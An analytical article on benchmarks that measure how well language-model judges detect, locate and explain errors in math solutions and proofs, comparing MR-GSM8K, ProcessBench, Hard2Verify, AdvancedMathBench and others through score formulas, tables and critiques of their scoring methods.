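MR-GSM8K contains about 3,000 model-written solutions to school problems, a little over half of them wrong. Zeng and colleagues score verdicts, steps and explanations together:

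MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × *L*/*N* + *w*₃ × *D*/*N*.

Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce their published totals. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing:

MCC = (*A* × *R* − (*N* − *R*) × (*M* − *A*)) / √((*A* + *N* − *R*) × *M* × *N* × (*R* + *M* − *A*)).

MR-Score uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to score verdicts because many models accept or reject nearly every solution. On a test split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions, such a model gets about 50 percent verdict accuracy but an MCC near zero. The judge in the running example has an MCC of 0.70 and an MR-Score of 0.60.

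The table gives their results, in percent, for three models prompted without worked examples. The balanced F1 is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | First error located | MR-Score | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 57.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2 | 98.3 | 29.1 | 17.2 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 77.3 | 52.3 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 |

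Llama3-8B rejected almost every solution, including 97 percent of the correct ones. It therefore tried to locate nearly every error, and it succeeded in 29 percent of the wrong solutions. The MR-Score ranks it above DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, while the balanced F1 ranks it well below, because only the MCC term of the MR-Score, with a weight of 0.2, depends on correct solutions. The balanced F1 ranking is more sensible for a tutor who also marks correct work.

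Neither total shows the size of the gap, which has to be calculated from the separate scores. GPT-4-Turbo explained the error correctly in 46.3 percent of the wrong solutions, so its gap between detection and explanation is 91.8 − 46.3 = 45.5 points. Failures to locate the error account for 43.0 of those points, and failures to explain it account for only 2.5.

### Why the scores cannot simply be subtracted

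It is tempting to measure the gap by taking location accuracy away from verdict accuracy. But guessing gives about 1/2 on an evenly split verdict test and only 1/*n* on the location of an error in *n* steps (or 1/(*n* + 1) if the judge may also answer "none"). Suppose a judge scores 70 percent for verdicts and 60 percent for locations in five-step solutions. One way to allow for guessing is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

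Corrected for chance, the verdict score is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40 and the location score is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.50. The judge's raw accuracy is 10 points lower on location than on verdicts, but its location score is further above chance.

Even 1/*n* is too low a baseline when errors cluster. Zheng and colleagues found that a large proportion of first errors in ProcessBench come early, within the first four steps for the school problems. In MR-GSM8K, solutions to the longest kind of question average 11.3 steps, with the first error at step 4.5 on average. A judge that always answers "step 3" without reading the solution could beat random guessing on such a test. A fairer baseline is the score from always naming the most common position. Researchers who plant errors can avoid the problem by spreading them evenly over the steps.

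The gap defined earlier, (*R* − *D*) / *N*, avoids part of this difficulty because both counts come from the same wrong solutions, but it still depends on chance. A judge that rejects every solution and picks a step at random has, on average, a location gap of 90 points on ten-step solutions and 67 points on three-step solutions.

A more informative figure is *L*/*R*, the share of rejected wrong solutions in which the judge found the error. It is 67 percent in the running example. A student or author can use it to decide how far to trust the location the judge gives after rejecting a solution. It is also less sensitive to how readily the judge rejects. When Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, two of them correct solutions, Claude 3 Haiku's rejection rate on wrong solutions fell from 51.7 to 8.1 percent, and its exact-step accuracy fell from 17.2 to 2.3 percent.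 *L*/*R* fell only from 33 to 28 percent, so most of the drop in exact-step accuracy came from rejecting fewer wrong solutions.

*L*/*R* can mislead when a judge rejects only solutions with glaring errors, since those errors are probably also easier to locate. Researchers should therefore report *L*/*R* with the rejection rates for wrong and correct solutions, and with the guessing baseline.

### How imperfect step checks produce a gap

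A judge can have a large gap even if it has no special difficulty locating errors. Suppose a judge checks each step separately, rejects the solution if any step looks wrong, and names the first such step. It catches a bad step with probability *s* and passes a good one with probability *c*, and the checks are independent. The solution has *n* steps, and only step *t* is bad.

The judge accepts this solution only if it misses the bad step and passes all *n* − 1 good ones. It names the right step only if it passes the *t* − 1 good steps before the error and then catches the error. So

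probability of rejection = 1 − (1 − *s*) × *c*^(*n* − 1),

probability of the right location = *s* × *c*^(*t* − 1).

On ten-step solutions with an error at step 6, a judge with *s* = 0.70 and *c* = 0.95 rejects 81 percent of the solutions and correctly locates the error in 54 percent. In another 23 percent it flags an earlier step, and in 4 percent it misses the error and flags a later step. The gap between detecting and locating the error is 27 points, although the judge uses the same checks for both.

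The gap between detecting and locating errors comes entirely from false alarms, which are correct steps that the judge marks as wrong. False alarms raise the rejection rate for wrong solutions, which count as detected whatever the reason for rejecting them, but they make the judge report the wrong location. They also make it reject correct solutions. If *c* is the probability that the judge accepts a correct step, it rejects a correct ten-step solution with probability 1 − *c*^10, which is 40 percent.

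| Case | Wrong solutions rejected | Error located | Located, of those rejected | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, error at step 6, *s* = 0.70, *c* = 0.95 | 81% | 54% | 67% | 40% |
| Same, error at step 1 | 81% | 70% | 86% | 40% |
| Same, error at step 10 | 81% | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| 30 steps, error at step 16 | 93% | 32% | 35% | 79% |
| 10 steps, error at step 6, *s* = 1 | 100% | 77% | 77% | 40% |
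| 10 steps, error at step 6, *c* = 0.99 | 73% | 67% | 92% | 10% |

Longer solutions raise the judge's detection score and lower its location score, even when its skill stays the same. Raising *s* to 1, so that the judge never misses a bad step, narrows the gap between the two scores only from 27 points to 23. Reducing false alarms from 5 percent of good steps to 1 percent instead narrows it to 6.

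This gives a simple check on published results. To reject a wrong solution but misplace the error, the judge has to raise a false alarm on one of the *n* − 1 correct steps. That is less likely than a false alarm somewhere in a correct solution of *n* steps. So in this model, if wrong and correct solutions are equally long, the location part of the gap can't exceed the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects.

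GPT-4-Turbo exceeds this limit on MR-GSM8K. It rejected 30.5 percent of the correct solutions, but it rejected 43.0 percent of the wrong ones without naming the right step. A constant false-alarm rate therefore can't explain the whole gap. Either the model raised more false alarms in wrong solutions than in correct ones, or some of its verdicts didn't come from checking steps. The wrong solutions may also be longer or belong to harder problems, which would explain part of the excess.

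The independence assumption ignores several things that matter in practice. A judge may solve the problem again and reject the solution because the answers differ, without having found a wrong step. Checks can also fail together, because later steps reuse an earlier false number. A judge that has misread the question is likely to object to several correct steps in the same solution and to none in the next. If false alarms cluster like this, the judge rejects fewer than 40 percent of correct ten-step solutions for the same average *c*. Some errors are also much easier to catch than others, so a single value of *s* is only an average.

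### Matching an explanation to the key

Comparing two explanations requires a person, a model or a set of rules, and each can give credit wrongly. To make the comparison easier, Zeng and colleagues told annotators to write down every reasonable description of the error. They then tested GPT-4-Turbo as a grader on 1,668 explanations from judges that had identified the right step. Its grades matched the human experts' 82 percent of the time and tended to be too generous.

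That leniency raised weaker judges' counts by the largest percentages. The experts accepted 677 of GPT-4's explanations and the model grader accepted 732, or 8 percent more. The count rose from 185 to 224 for Claude 2, or 21 percent, and from 99 to 139 for a version of Llama 2 trained on the task, or 40 percent. The MR-Scores barely changed, which Zeng and colleagues take as support for using the model grader, but the part of the gap due to wrong explanations did change. GPT-4 named the right step in 823 of 1,573 wrong solutions, so wrong explanations add about 9 points to its gap by the experts' count and 6 by the model grader's. The 2.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo above are probably too low for the same reason, since GPT-4-Turbo was the standard grader and would have been grading its own explanations.

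In FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues ask the judge to call each solution correct or flawed and to describe any error it finds. For flawed solutions, a Claude model then decides whether the judge described the same error as the expert notes. One of the test collections, Modified TheoremQA, has 95 university-level problems with planted errors that the researchers reviewed by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 98.9 percent of the flawed solutions in this collection and described the recorded error in 74.7 percent.

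This method can mark a good explanation wrong if its wording or emphasis differs from the expert's. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may favour certain styles, and two of the five models they tested were themselves Claude models. To estimate how high a score could reasonably go, they showed a model the correct and flawed solutions side by side and had it describe the first error. Its descriptions matched the key 92.6 percent of the time on Modified TheoremQA but only 73.8 percent on a collection of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.4 percent on the science questions without seeing the correct solution, which is 34.6 points below a perfect score but only 8.4 points below the score reached with the correct solution shown.

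Another approach is to have the judge quote the faulty passage. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in machine-learning papers to make 713 flawed versions, and had models return up to ten excerpts from each, with the most serious suspected error first. An excerpt counts as a hit if a model grader says that it matches the key, or if its wording is close enough to a recorded passage. The measure of closeness is

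similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text in words),

and anything above 0.5 passes. If the key holds "96 × 3 = 278 dollars" and the judge quotes "96 × 3 = 278", one edit in six words gives a similarity of 0.83.

GPT-5 did best, with a hit in 39.1 percent of the flawed versions within ten guesses, but only 9.0 percent on its first guess. The ten-guess figure depends partly on how many excerpts a model returns, because extra guesses carry no penalty. GPT-5 typically returned nine and Gemini 2.5 Pro four. Gemini scored about half as high as GPT-5 within ten guesses, at 19.8 percent, but was much closer on the first guess, at 6.6 percent.

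Xi and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgments in 253 cases and found that the scoring wrongly gave credit in six and wrongly withheld it in one, so the matching seems reliable. However, it tests location more than explanation, since a judge can quote the right passage but object to it for a bad reason. The scores are also low partly by design, because Xi and colleagues discarded any planted error that the model that wrote it could find again. Only 7 percent of the errors GPT-5 planted passed all the difficulty filters. The 39.1 percent therefore describes performance on errors selected to be hard, in whole papers rather than ten-step solutions.

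Fixed rules are cheaper than a model grader and easier to inspect. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used a points system to study whether a review by a different model finds errors that a second review by the same model would miss. The material was 30 pieces of Korean software writing, such as code and tutorials, with 150 planted errors. A reviewer's finding needs 2 points to match an error in the key:

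- 3 points for giving the same line number, or 1 point for a line within five of it.
- Up to 4 points for keywords, in proportion to how many of the key's words the finding contains.
- 1 point for the right type of error.

A reviewer who gives the right line number gets full credit, even if the explanation is wrong. In the pens problem, "line 2, because the discount has to come off first" would get full credit, although the reason is false. A reviewer who gives a nearby line and the right error type also passes, even without describing the error. But a reviewer who finds a real mistake that nobody planted is scored as having given a false positive.

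The keywords are in Korean, but in one run 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, so correct findings in those reviews could miss the keyword points. Song points this out and also says that nobody checked the matches by hand. In the main result, one review by each of two models matched 57 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by the same model matched 43 percent. Some of that difference could come from the language of the reviews.

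### A result that may come from miscounting

Scoring can also go wrong if the judge and the answer key number the steps differently. This may have happened in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), in which Zhang, Fu and Jin asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to solve 800 problems from ProcessBench and, separately, to name the first wrong step in a given solution to each one. GPT-5 solved 97.4 percent of the school problems and recognized 97.1 percent of the correct solutions to them as correct. But it correctly named the first wrong step in only 4.8 percent of the incorrect solutions, and GPT-4 did so in 4.7 percent.

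Those last two figures are suspiciously low. The wrong solutions average 5.3 steps, so a judge that rejected all of them and picked a step at random would have scored about 19 percent. Other models do far better on the same test. In Wu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3, using a majority vote over eight attempts, got 72.1 percent of all of ProcessBench right under exact matching. Even if it accepted every correct solution, it must have located the error in at least 57 percent of the wrong ones, most of which come from harder problems.

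GPT-4 and GPT-5 have very high accuracy on correct solutions and almost none on wrong ones, likely because they numbered the steps differently from ProcessBench's answer key. In the key, steps are numbered from 0, and −1 means "no error". If the models counted from 1, their answer for every correctly located error would be one too high and would be marked wrong. On wrong solutions, they would score only when they picked the step just before the real error. Their accuracy on correct solutions would not change, because −1 means the same thing under either numbering.

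In one of the paper's examples, a solution for tan 315° wrongly says that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. The answer key places the error at step 2, while GPT-4 answered "step 3" and quoted exactly that mistake. Zhang and colleagues present this as right criticism with the wrong location, but step 2 is the third step when counting from 0, so GPT-4 may have meant the same step.

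A one-step shift in numbering doesn't explain every mismatch. In another example, about counting a girl's good and bad days in a month, the answer key lists the error at step 2, but GPT-4 placed it at step 5, where it had found a real counting error. Zhang and colleagues quote the annotated error as the claim that 30 − 24 leaves 6 days. That claim is true, so they may have quoted the wrong step, but GPT-4's answer would be too late under either numbering.

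The mismatch remains an inference, because the paper describes the prompt but does not print it. Adding one to every step number in the key and rescoring the saved answers would settle this. The program that compared final answers may also have been at fault. GPT-5 solved only 30.5 percent of the problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, but Lightman and colleagues' system had already solved 78 percent of a test set from that collection in 2023.

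If the numbering is off, that also undermines Zhang and colleagues' main finding, that both models assessed solutions much more accurately on problems they could solve themselves. On the school problems, about 187 of GPT-5's 197 successful assessments were of correct solutions. Easy problems are more likely to have correct solutions in the test, and GPT-5 is more likely to solve them, so the association could appear even if solving a problem didn't help it find errors. The paper also doesn't report how often the models rejected wrong solutions, so even with the right numbering, its figures could not give the size of the gap between detecting and diagnosing errors.

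## How large the measured gap is

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues published BIG-Bench Mistake, an early test of whether models can locate errors. It contains 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, each labeled with its first mistake. The five tasks need no expertise: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing nested brackets in the right order. About 85 percent of the solutions the judges saw ended in a wrong answer.

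GPT-4 did best of the five models tested. When asked one question about the whole solution, it correctly identified the mistaken step, or said there was no mistake, for 39.8 percent of the solutions. When it judged each step in turn, its accuracy was 52.9 percent. GPT-3.5 never scored above 15 percent.

Tyen and colleagues also turned each reply into a verdict on the final answer, counting any named mistake as a prediction that the answer was wrong. On arithmetic, GPT-4 scored 73 on these verdicts (an F1 averaged over right and wrong answers) and 44 percent on locating the mistake. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 78 on the verdicts, so GPT-4 was poor at detecting errors here as well as locating them, despite the 29-point difference between its two scores.

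### The retest with reasoning models

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the same five tasks to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The table shows the percentage of solutions for which each model gave the right location.

| Task | GPT-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
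|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 56.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 65.6 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 59.2 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

The comparison slightly overstates the newer models' improvement, because the GPT-4 figures match its 2023 results with a single question about the whole solution. With a prompt that made it reason about each step separately, GPT-4 reached 90.7 percent on tracking objects. On arithmetic, however, it scored no higher than 44 percent with any of the three prompts, so the newer models did improve there. Training on reasoning doesn't guarantee an improvement. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 25.0 percent on logical deduction, well below GPT-4.

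The retest reports no verdicts, but a high location score limits how large the gap can be. On arithmetic, o3 was wrong about 27 of the 300 solutions. Even if it rejected all 27 and blamed the wrong step each time, the gap would be only 11 percent of the 238 solutions that contain a mistake. For GPT-4, the upper limit is 71 percent. The gap on simple arithmetic has therefore become small for good reasoning models.

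### ProcessBench: four levels of difficulty

Most of BIG-Bench Mistake isn't mathematics. ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) has 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems from four datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly Olympiad-level problems). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions, and the errors occurred naturally.

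People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error. They could consult a reference solution, because annotators who were unsure how to solve a problem had become slow and hesitant. Three people marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more people marked it until three gave the same answer.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with the right answer but a wrong step | First three annotators agreed: wrong solutions | First three annotators agreed: correct solutions | GPT-4o, balanced F1 | o1-mini, balanced F1 |
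|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% | 53.5 | 82.4 |

On the hardest problems, about half of the solutions with the right final answer contain a wrong step.

People also agreed less often on where the first error was as the problems got harder. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, nearly all because the annotators could not agree. The remaining errors are therefore the ones people find easier to locate, so location scores on ProcessBench are probably higher than they would be on an unfiltered set.

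These scores date from 2024, when o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 87.9. That left little room for improvement, since Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the recorded error locations may be wrong, especially for Olympiad problems. The scores also cover only error location, so they don't measure the gap between detecting and diagnosing errors.

### Hard2Verify: errors by frontier models

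By 2025, strong judges were more capable than the models that wrote the solutions in ProcessBench. Hard2Verify (Pandit et al., October 2025) uses 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models available, wrote the solutions.

After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. The project employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. Judging by the published percentages, 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four of those, out of 72 attempts.

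Almost four fifths of the solutions are to open-ended problems, such as proofs. These problems have no short final answer to compare, so a judge is less likely to reach a verdict without reading the steps.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges. Their headline results show a large difference between verdicts and locations:

| Judge | Verdict, balanced F1 | First error, balanced F1 | Correct solutions accepted, verdict prompt | Correct solutions accepted, location prompt |
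|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 | 81.0% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 97.6% | 81.0% |
| o3 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 90.5% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.7 | 60.6 | 88.1% | 78.6% |

The two F1 columns come from different prompts, so the difference between them does not measure the gap. For the verdicts, the judge labelled every step correct or incorrect, and Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if the judge labelled any step incorrect. For the locations, the judge only had to give the number of the first incorrect step.

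Gemini accepted 34 of the 42 correct solutions when it labelled every step, but only 22 when it had to name the first error. If it had still accepted 34, its location score would have been 63.7 instead of 52.5. So about 11 of the 33 points between Gemini's two scores come from accepting fewer correct solutions, not from putting errors in the wrong place. The wording may be part of the reason, since the location prompt starts with an instruction to identify the first incorrect step and only later allows for there being none. But GPT-5-mini accepted slightly more correct solutions under that prompt, so the wording can't affect every model in the same way.

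#### Verdict and location from the same replies

A fairer comparison is possible because Pandit and colleagues also derived a location from the step labels, by taking the first step that the judge had marked incorrect. Verdict and location then come from the same reply, and the judge accepts the same correct solutions in both. They report the balanced accuracy of these derived locations, which is the plain average of the accuracies on correct and wrong solutions. The share of errors located follows from it:

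errors located = 2 × balanced accuracy − correct solutions accepted.

For Gemini this is 2 × 66.11 − 80.95 = 51.27 percent, or 81 of the 158 wrong solutions. The table gives the same calculation for the other judges.

| Judge | Wrong solutions rejected (of 158) | First error located | Gap, in points | Located, of those rejected | Correct solutions rejected (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 26 | 72% | 6 |
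| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 39 | 57% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 35 | 41% | 1 |
| o3 | 120 | 72 | 30 | 60% | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 126 | 81 | 28 | 64% | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | 10 | 14 | 31% | 1 |

The gap therefore remains when the prompt difference is removed. It is 26 points for the best judge and between 28 and 39 for the other strong ones. When GPT-5 rejected a wrong solution, it identified the faulty step about seven times in ten, compared with about four in ten for Claude Sonnet 4.

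GPT-4.1 has the smallest gap in the table, but only because it rejected so few wrong solutions. Pandit and colleagues found this pattern in weaker judges generally, which mark nearly every step as correct and so wrongly flag few steps but also detect few errors.

#### Early and late answers

Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, rejected very few correct solutions, and when they misplaced the first error, they named a later step more than half the time. A judge that names a step before the first error has marked a correct step as incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 marked only 27 of the 1,080 correct steps as incorrect, and at least one of those was in the correct solution it rejected. So at most 26 of its 55 misplaced errors were too early, and at least 29 were too late. By the same reasoning, at least 27 of o4-mini's 53 misplaced errors were too late.

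The marking rule counts steps that depend on an error as wrong too, so the wrong solutions have about five wrong steps each. A judge that misses the first one can still reject the solution because of a later one, which counts as detecting the error but not as locating it. This widens the gap even if the judge finds every step equally hard to check.

The counts don't show whether GPT-5's and Gemini's misplaced errors are early or late. Gemini marked 128 correct steps as incorrect, more than enough to account for all 62 of its misplaced errors.

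#### Does labelling every step help?

Pandit and colleagues compared the two ways of locating an error. Deriving the location from step labels raised GPT-5's balanced F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the open model Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. They suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the model is capable enough.

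This explanation fits GPT-5 better than Gemini. GPT-5 located 107 errors with step labels and 99 when asked directly. Gemini located no more errors with step labels (81) than when asked directly (83), and its whole gain in F1 came from accepting more correct solutions. Switching prompts would have made almost no difference to a tutor using Gemini who already knew that the pupil's answer was wrong.

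More reasoning did help with labelling steps. Moving gpt-oss-120b from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its balanced F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. But a majority vote over up to 16 short attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20b brought no meaningful gain. Pandit and colleagues think many rushed readings can't replace one careful reading because each step has to be checked in order.

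#### Which errors the judges miss

Scores on ProcessBench did not reliably predict scores on Hard2Verify. On the first-error task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5 because it located only two of the 158 errors in Hard2Verify.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as an error. Pandit and colleagues read Seed-OSS-36B's replies and found that it repeatedly accepted claims with incomplete support. In one solution, Gemini had shown that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude had split a proof into cases and left one out. Every line in such solutions can look reasonable, so the judge has to detect what is missing.

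The difficulty of catching a mistake also depends on which model wrote the solution. The three models that wrote solutions also served as judges, and each caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch overall, including for Gemini itself. A gap measured on weak models' solutions may therefore understate the gap for strong models' solutions.

### AdvancedMathBench: diagnosis of university-level proofs

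Hard2Verify grades error locations but not explanations. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grades both, on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts wrote an analysis of each proof and recorded where it went wrong. They distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. Kong and colleagues did not stop at the first error because the earliest one in a model's proof is often trivial and the fatal one comes later.

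Each judge's replies get two scores. The first depends only on the verdict. For the second, a model grader also checks the judge's error location and reasoning against the experts' analysis. The full gap between detection and diagnosis is the difference between the two scores on invalid proofs.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound diagnosis | Gap, in points | Sound diagnosis, of those rejected |
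|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 18.2 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 14.8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 14.2 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 9.9 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 6.7 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 | 92% |

The gap averages 12.3 points across all 11 judges and is widest for those that reject the most invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 has almost no gap. When it rejected an invalid proof, it nearly always gave a good reason, but it accepted 62 percent of the invalid proofs. Its objections are the most trustworthy in the table, but GPT-5.5 is more useful to an author who wants to know whether a proof is sound.

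Some of GPT-5.5's bad diagnoses may come from excessive strictness. Of the 95 valid proofs it rejected in the error analysis, it rejected 94 because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a real gap. If it applies the same standard to an invalid proof, it will sometimes reject the proof over something harmless and miss the fatal error, so its verdict counts as correct even though its diagnosis is wrong.

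Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66 percent had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and false claims, and 22 percent had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 made only two structural errors in its own 94 failed proofs. A model can evidently avoid a kind of error when writing a proof and still miss it in someone else's.

The gaps are narrower than on Hard2Verify even though the judges also had to explain the errors. But the tests differ, so this doesn't show that newer models have closed the gap. A model grader that compares two analyses can be less strict than an exact match on a step number, and a fatal error may be easier to identify than the earliest one. Kong and colleagues report that the grader agreed with experts 96.7 percent of the time. But the grader, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the judges, so its own score may be inflated.

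The proofs are also unusually hard to judge. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied, so detection rates should be higher on ordinary proofs.

They also used the two kinds of score to train that smaller model as a verifier. It rejected 67.3 percent of the invalid proofs in a held-out set when they rewarded only correct verdicts, and 72.1 percent when they also rewarded sound reasons. It accepted valid proofs at nearly the same rate in both cases. The held-out set has only 94 proofs, so the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that teaching a model to diagnose errors needn't make it worse at detecting them.

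### Handwritten work

Teachers usually mark handwritten work, which a model can also misread. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called FERMAT, built from 609 school problems for grades 7 to 12. GPT-4o added errors to correct solutions, the researchers checked each one, and 43 people copied the results by hand and photographed them. Of the 2,244 photographs, 340 are controls with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable.

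Nath and colleagues report balanced accuracy for detection and plain accuracy for location, so the two scores are not directly comparable. GPT-4o scored 65 percent on detection, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 45 percent on location. An appendix also reports plain accuracy for detection, which readers can combine with balanced accuracy to calculate how accurately each model judged wrong solutions and controls separately.

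| Model | Wrong solutions rejected (calculated) | Controls accepted (calculated) | Detection, plain accuracy | Location, plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 45% | about 85% | 51% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 88% | about 22% | 78% | 44% |

In plain accuracy, GPT-4o's scores on the two tasks differ by 6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 34. The two models located errors equally well, but GPT-4o-mini's gap is larger because it rejected almost every solution. Nath and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that the smaller models often reported an error for the wrong reason.

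Reading the handwriting accounts for much of the difficulty. Four models, including both of these, located 39 to 45 percent of errors from the photographs and 59 to 66 percent from typed text. A model that misreads a 7 as a 1 may well report an error in the wrong line, and being better at mathematics would not prevent that. All the models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

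### Naming a pupil's misconception

Tutors may also want to know the false belief behind a mistake. A pupil who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has probably added the tops and the bottoms separately, and will do so again. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on recognizing mistakes in tutoring conversations and on choosing the right misconception from a list of 55.

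| Model | Recognizing mistakes (F1 averaged over classes) | Naming the misconception (best of five prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.492 | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.473 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.438 | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 33.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.345 | 47.7% |

Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at recognizing mistakes and the worst at naming misconceptions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two tasks draw on different abilities. This may be true, but the evidence is weak, because with only five models the mild negative relation between the rankings could easily be chance. The scores for the two tasks also come from different collections of problems, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

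Their detection results do show that a bias toward labelling replies wrong can look like skill at detecting errors. Giving the models the whole conversation instead of only the pupil's last reply raised the average share of replies they labelled wrong from 56 to 80 percent. Their scores rose on two collections in which every reply was wrong, but all five fell on a collection that also included correct replies.

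Lee and colleagues also tested whether a correct diagnosis helps a tutor. They gave each model either the pupil's real misconception or a deliberately wrong one of the same general type, and had it teach a simulated pupil played by GPT-5-mini. The pupils then solved a new problem in 76.6 percent of cases with the right diagnosis and 80.8 percent with the wrong one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated pupils may have been too easy to teach.

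### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

One model, gpt-oss-120b, appears in three of these tests, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the material from that of the model. The figures in the ProcessBench row come from Wu and colleagues' results, on the assumption that the model accepted every correct solution. If it accepted fewer, the first two figures in that row would be slightly higher.

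| Test | Wrong solutions rejected | Located or diagnosed | Gap, in points | Right, of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (mostly competition problems, weaker authors) | 94% | 77% | 18 | 81% |
| Hard2Verify (Olympiad level, strong authors) | 80% | 51% | 28 | 64% |
| AdvancedMathBench (university proofs, fatal errors) | 39% | 32% | 7 | 83% |

The model detected fewer errors on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, and it correctly located fewer of those it did detect. On AdvancedMathBench, the gap is small mainly because the model accepted most of the invalid proofs. The gap is also small for o3 on simple arithmetic, but there the detection rate must be high.

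The widest well-measured gaps, 26 to 39 points, occur when strong models have to find the earliest flaw in a long Olympiad solution. These gaps are wide partly because the marking is strict. A model that misses the first error can still object to one of several later wrong steps, and it then gets credit for detecting an error but not for diagnosing it.

Researchers know much less about which kinds of error produce the gap. EIC-Math gives detection rates for nine types of planted error, and Kong and colleagues count the types that judges miss altogether. Neither set of figures shows which types judges detect but then misplace or misdescribe. Missing justification is plausibly one of them, because a judge may detect that a proof is incomplete but fail to identify which claim lacks support.

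The newest frontier judges in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both available by July 2026. The size of the gap for models released since then is unknown. On BIG-Bench Mistake, location scores rose by more than 40 points on some tasks between GPT-4 and o3, so the figures for GPT-5 and other models from the same period may be too pessimistic for current models.

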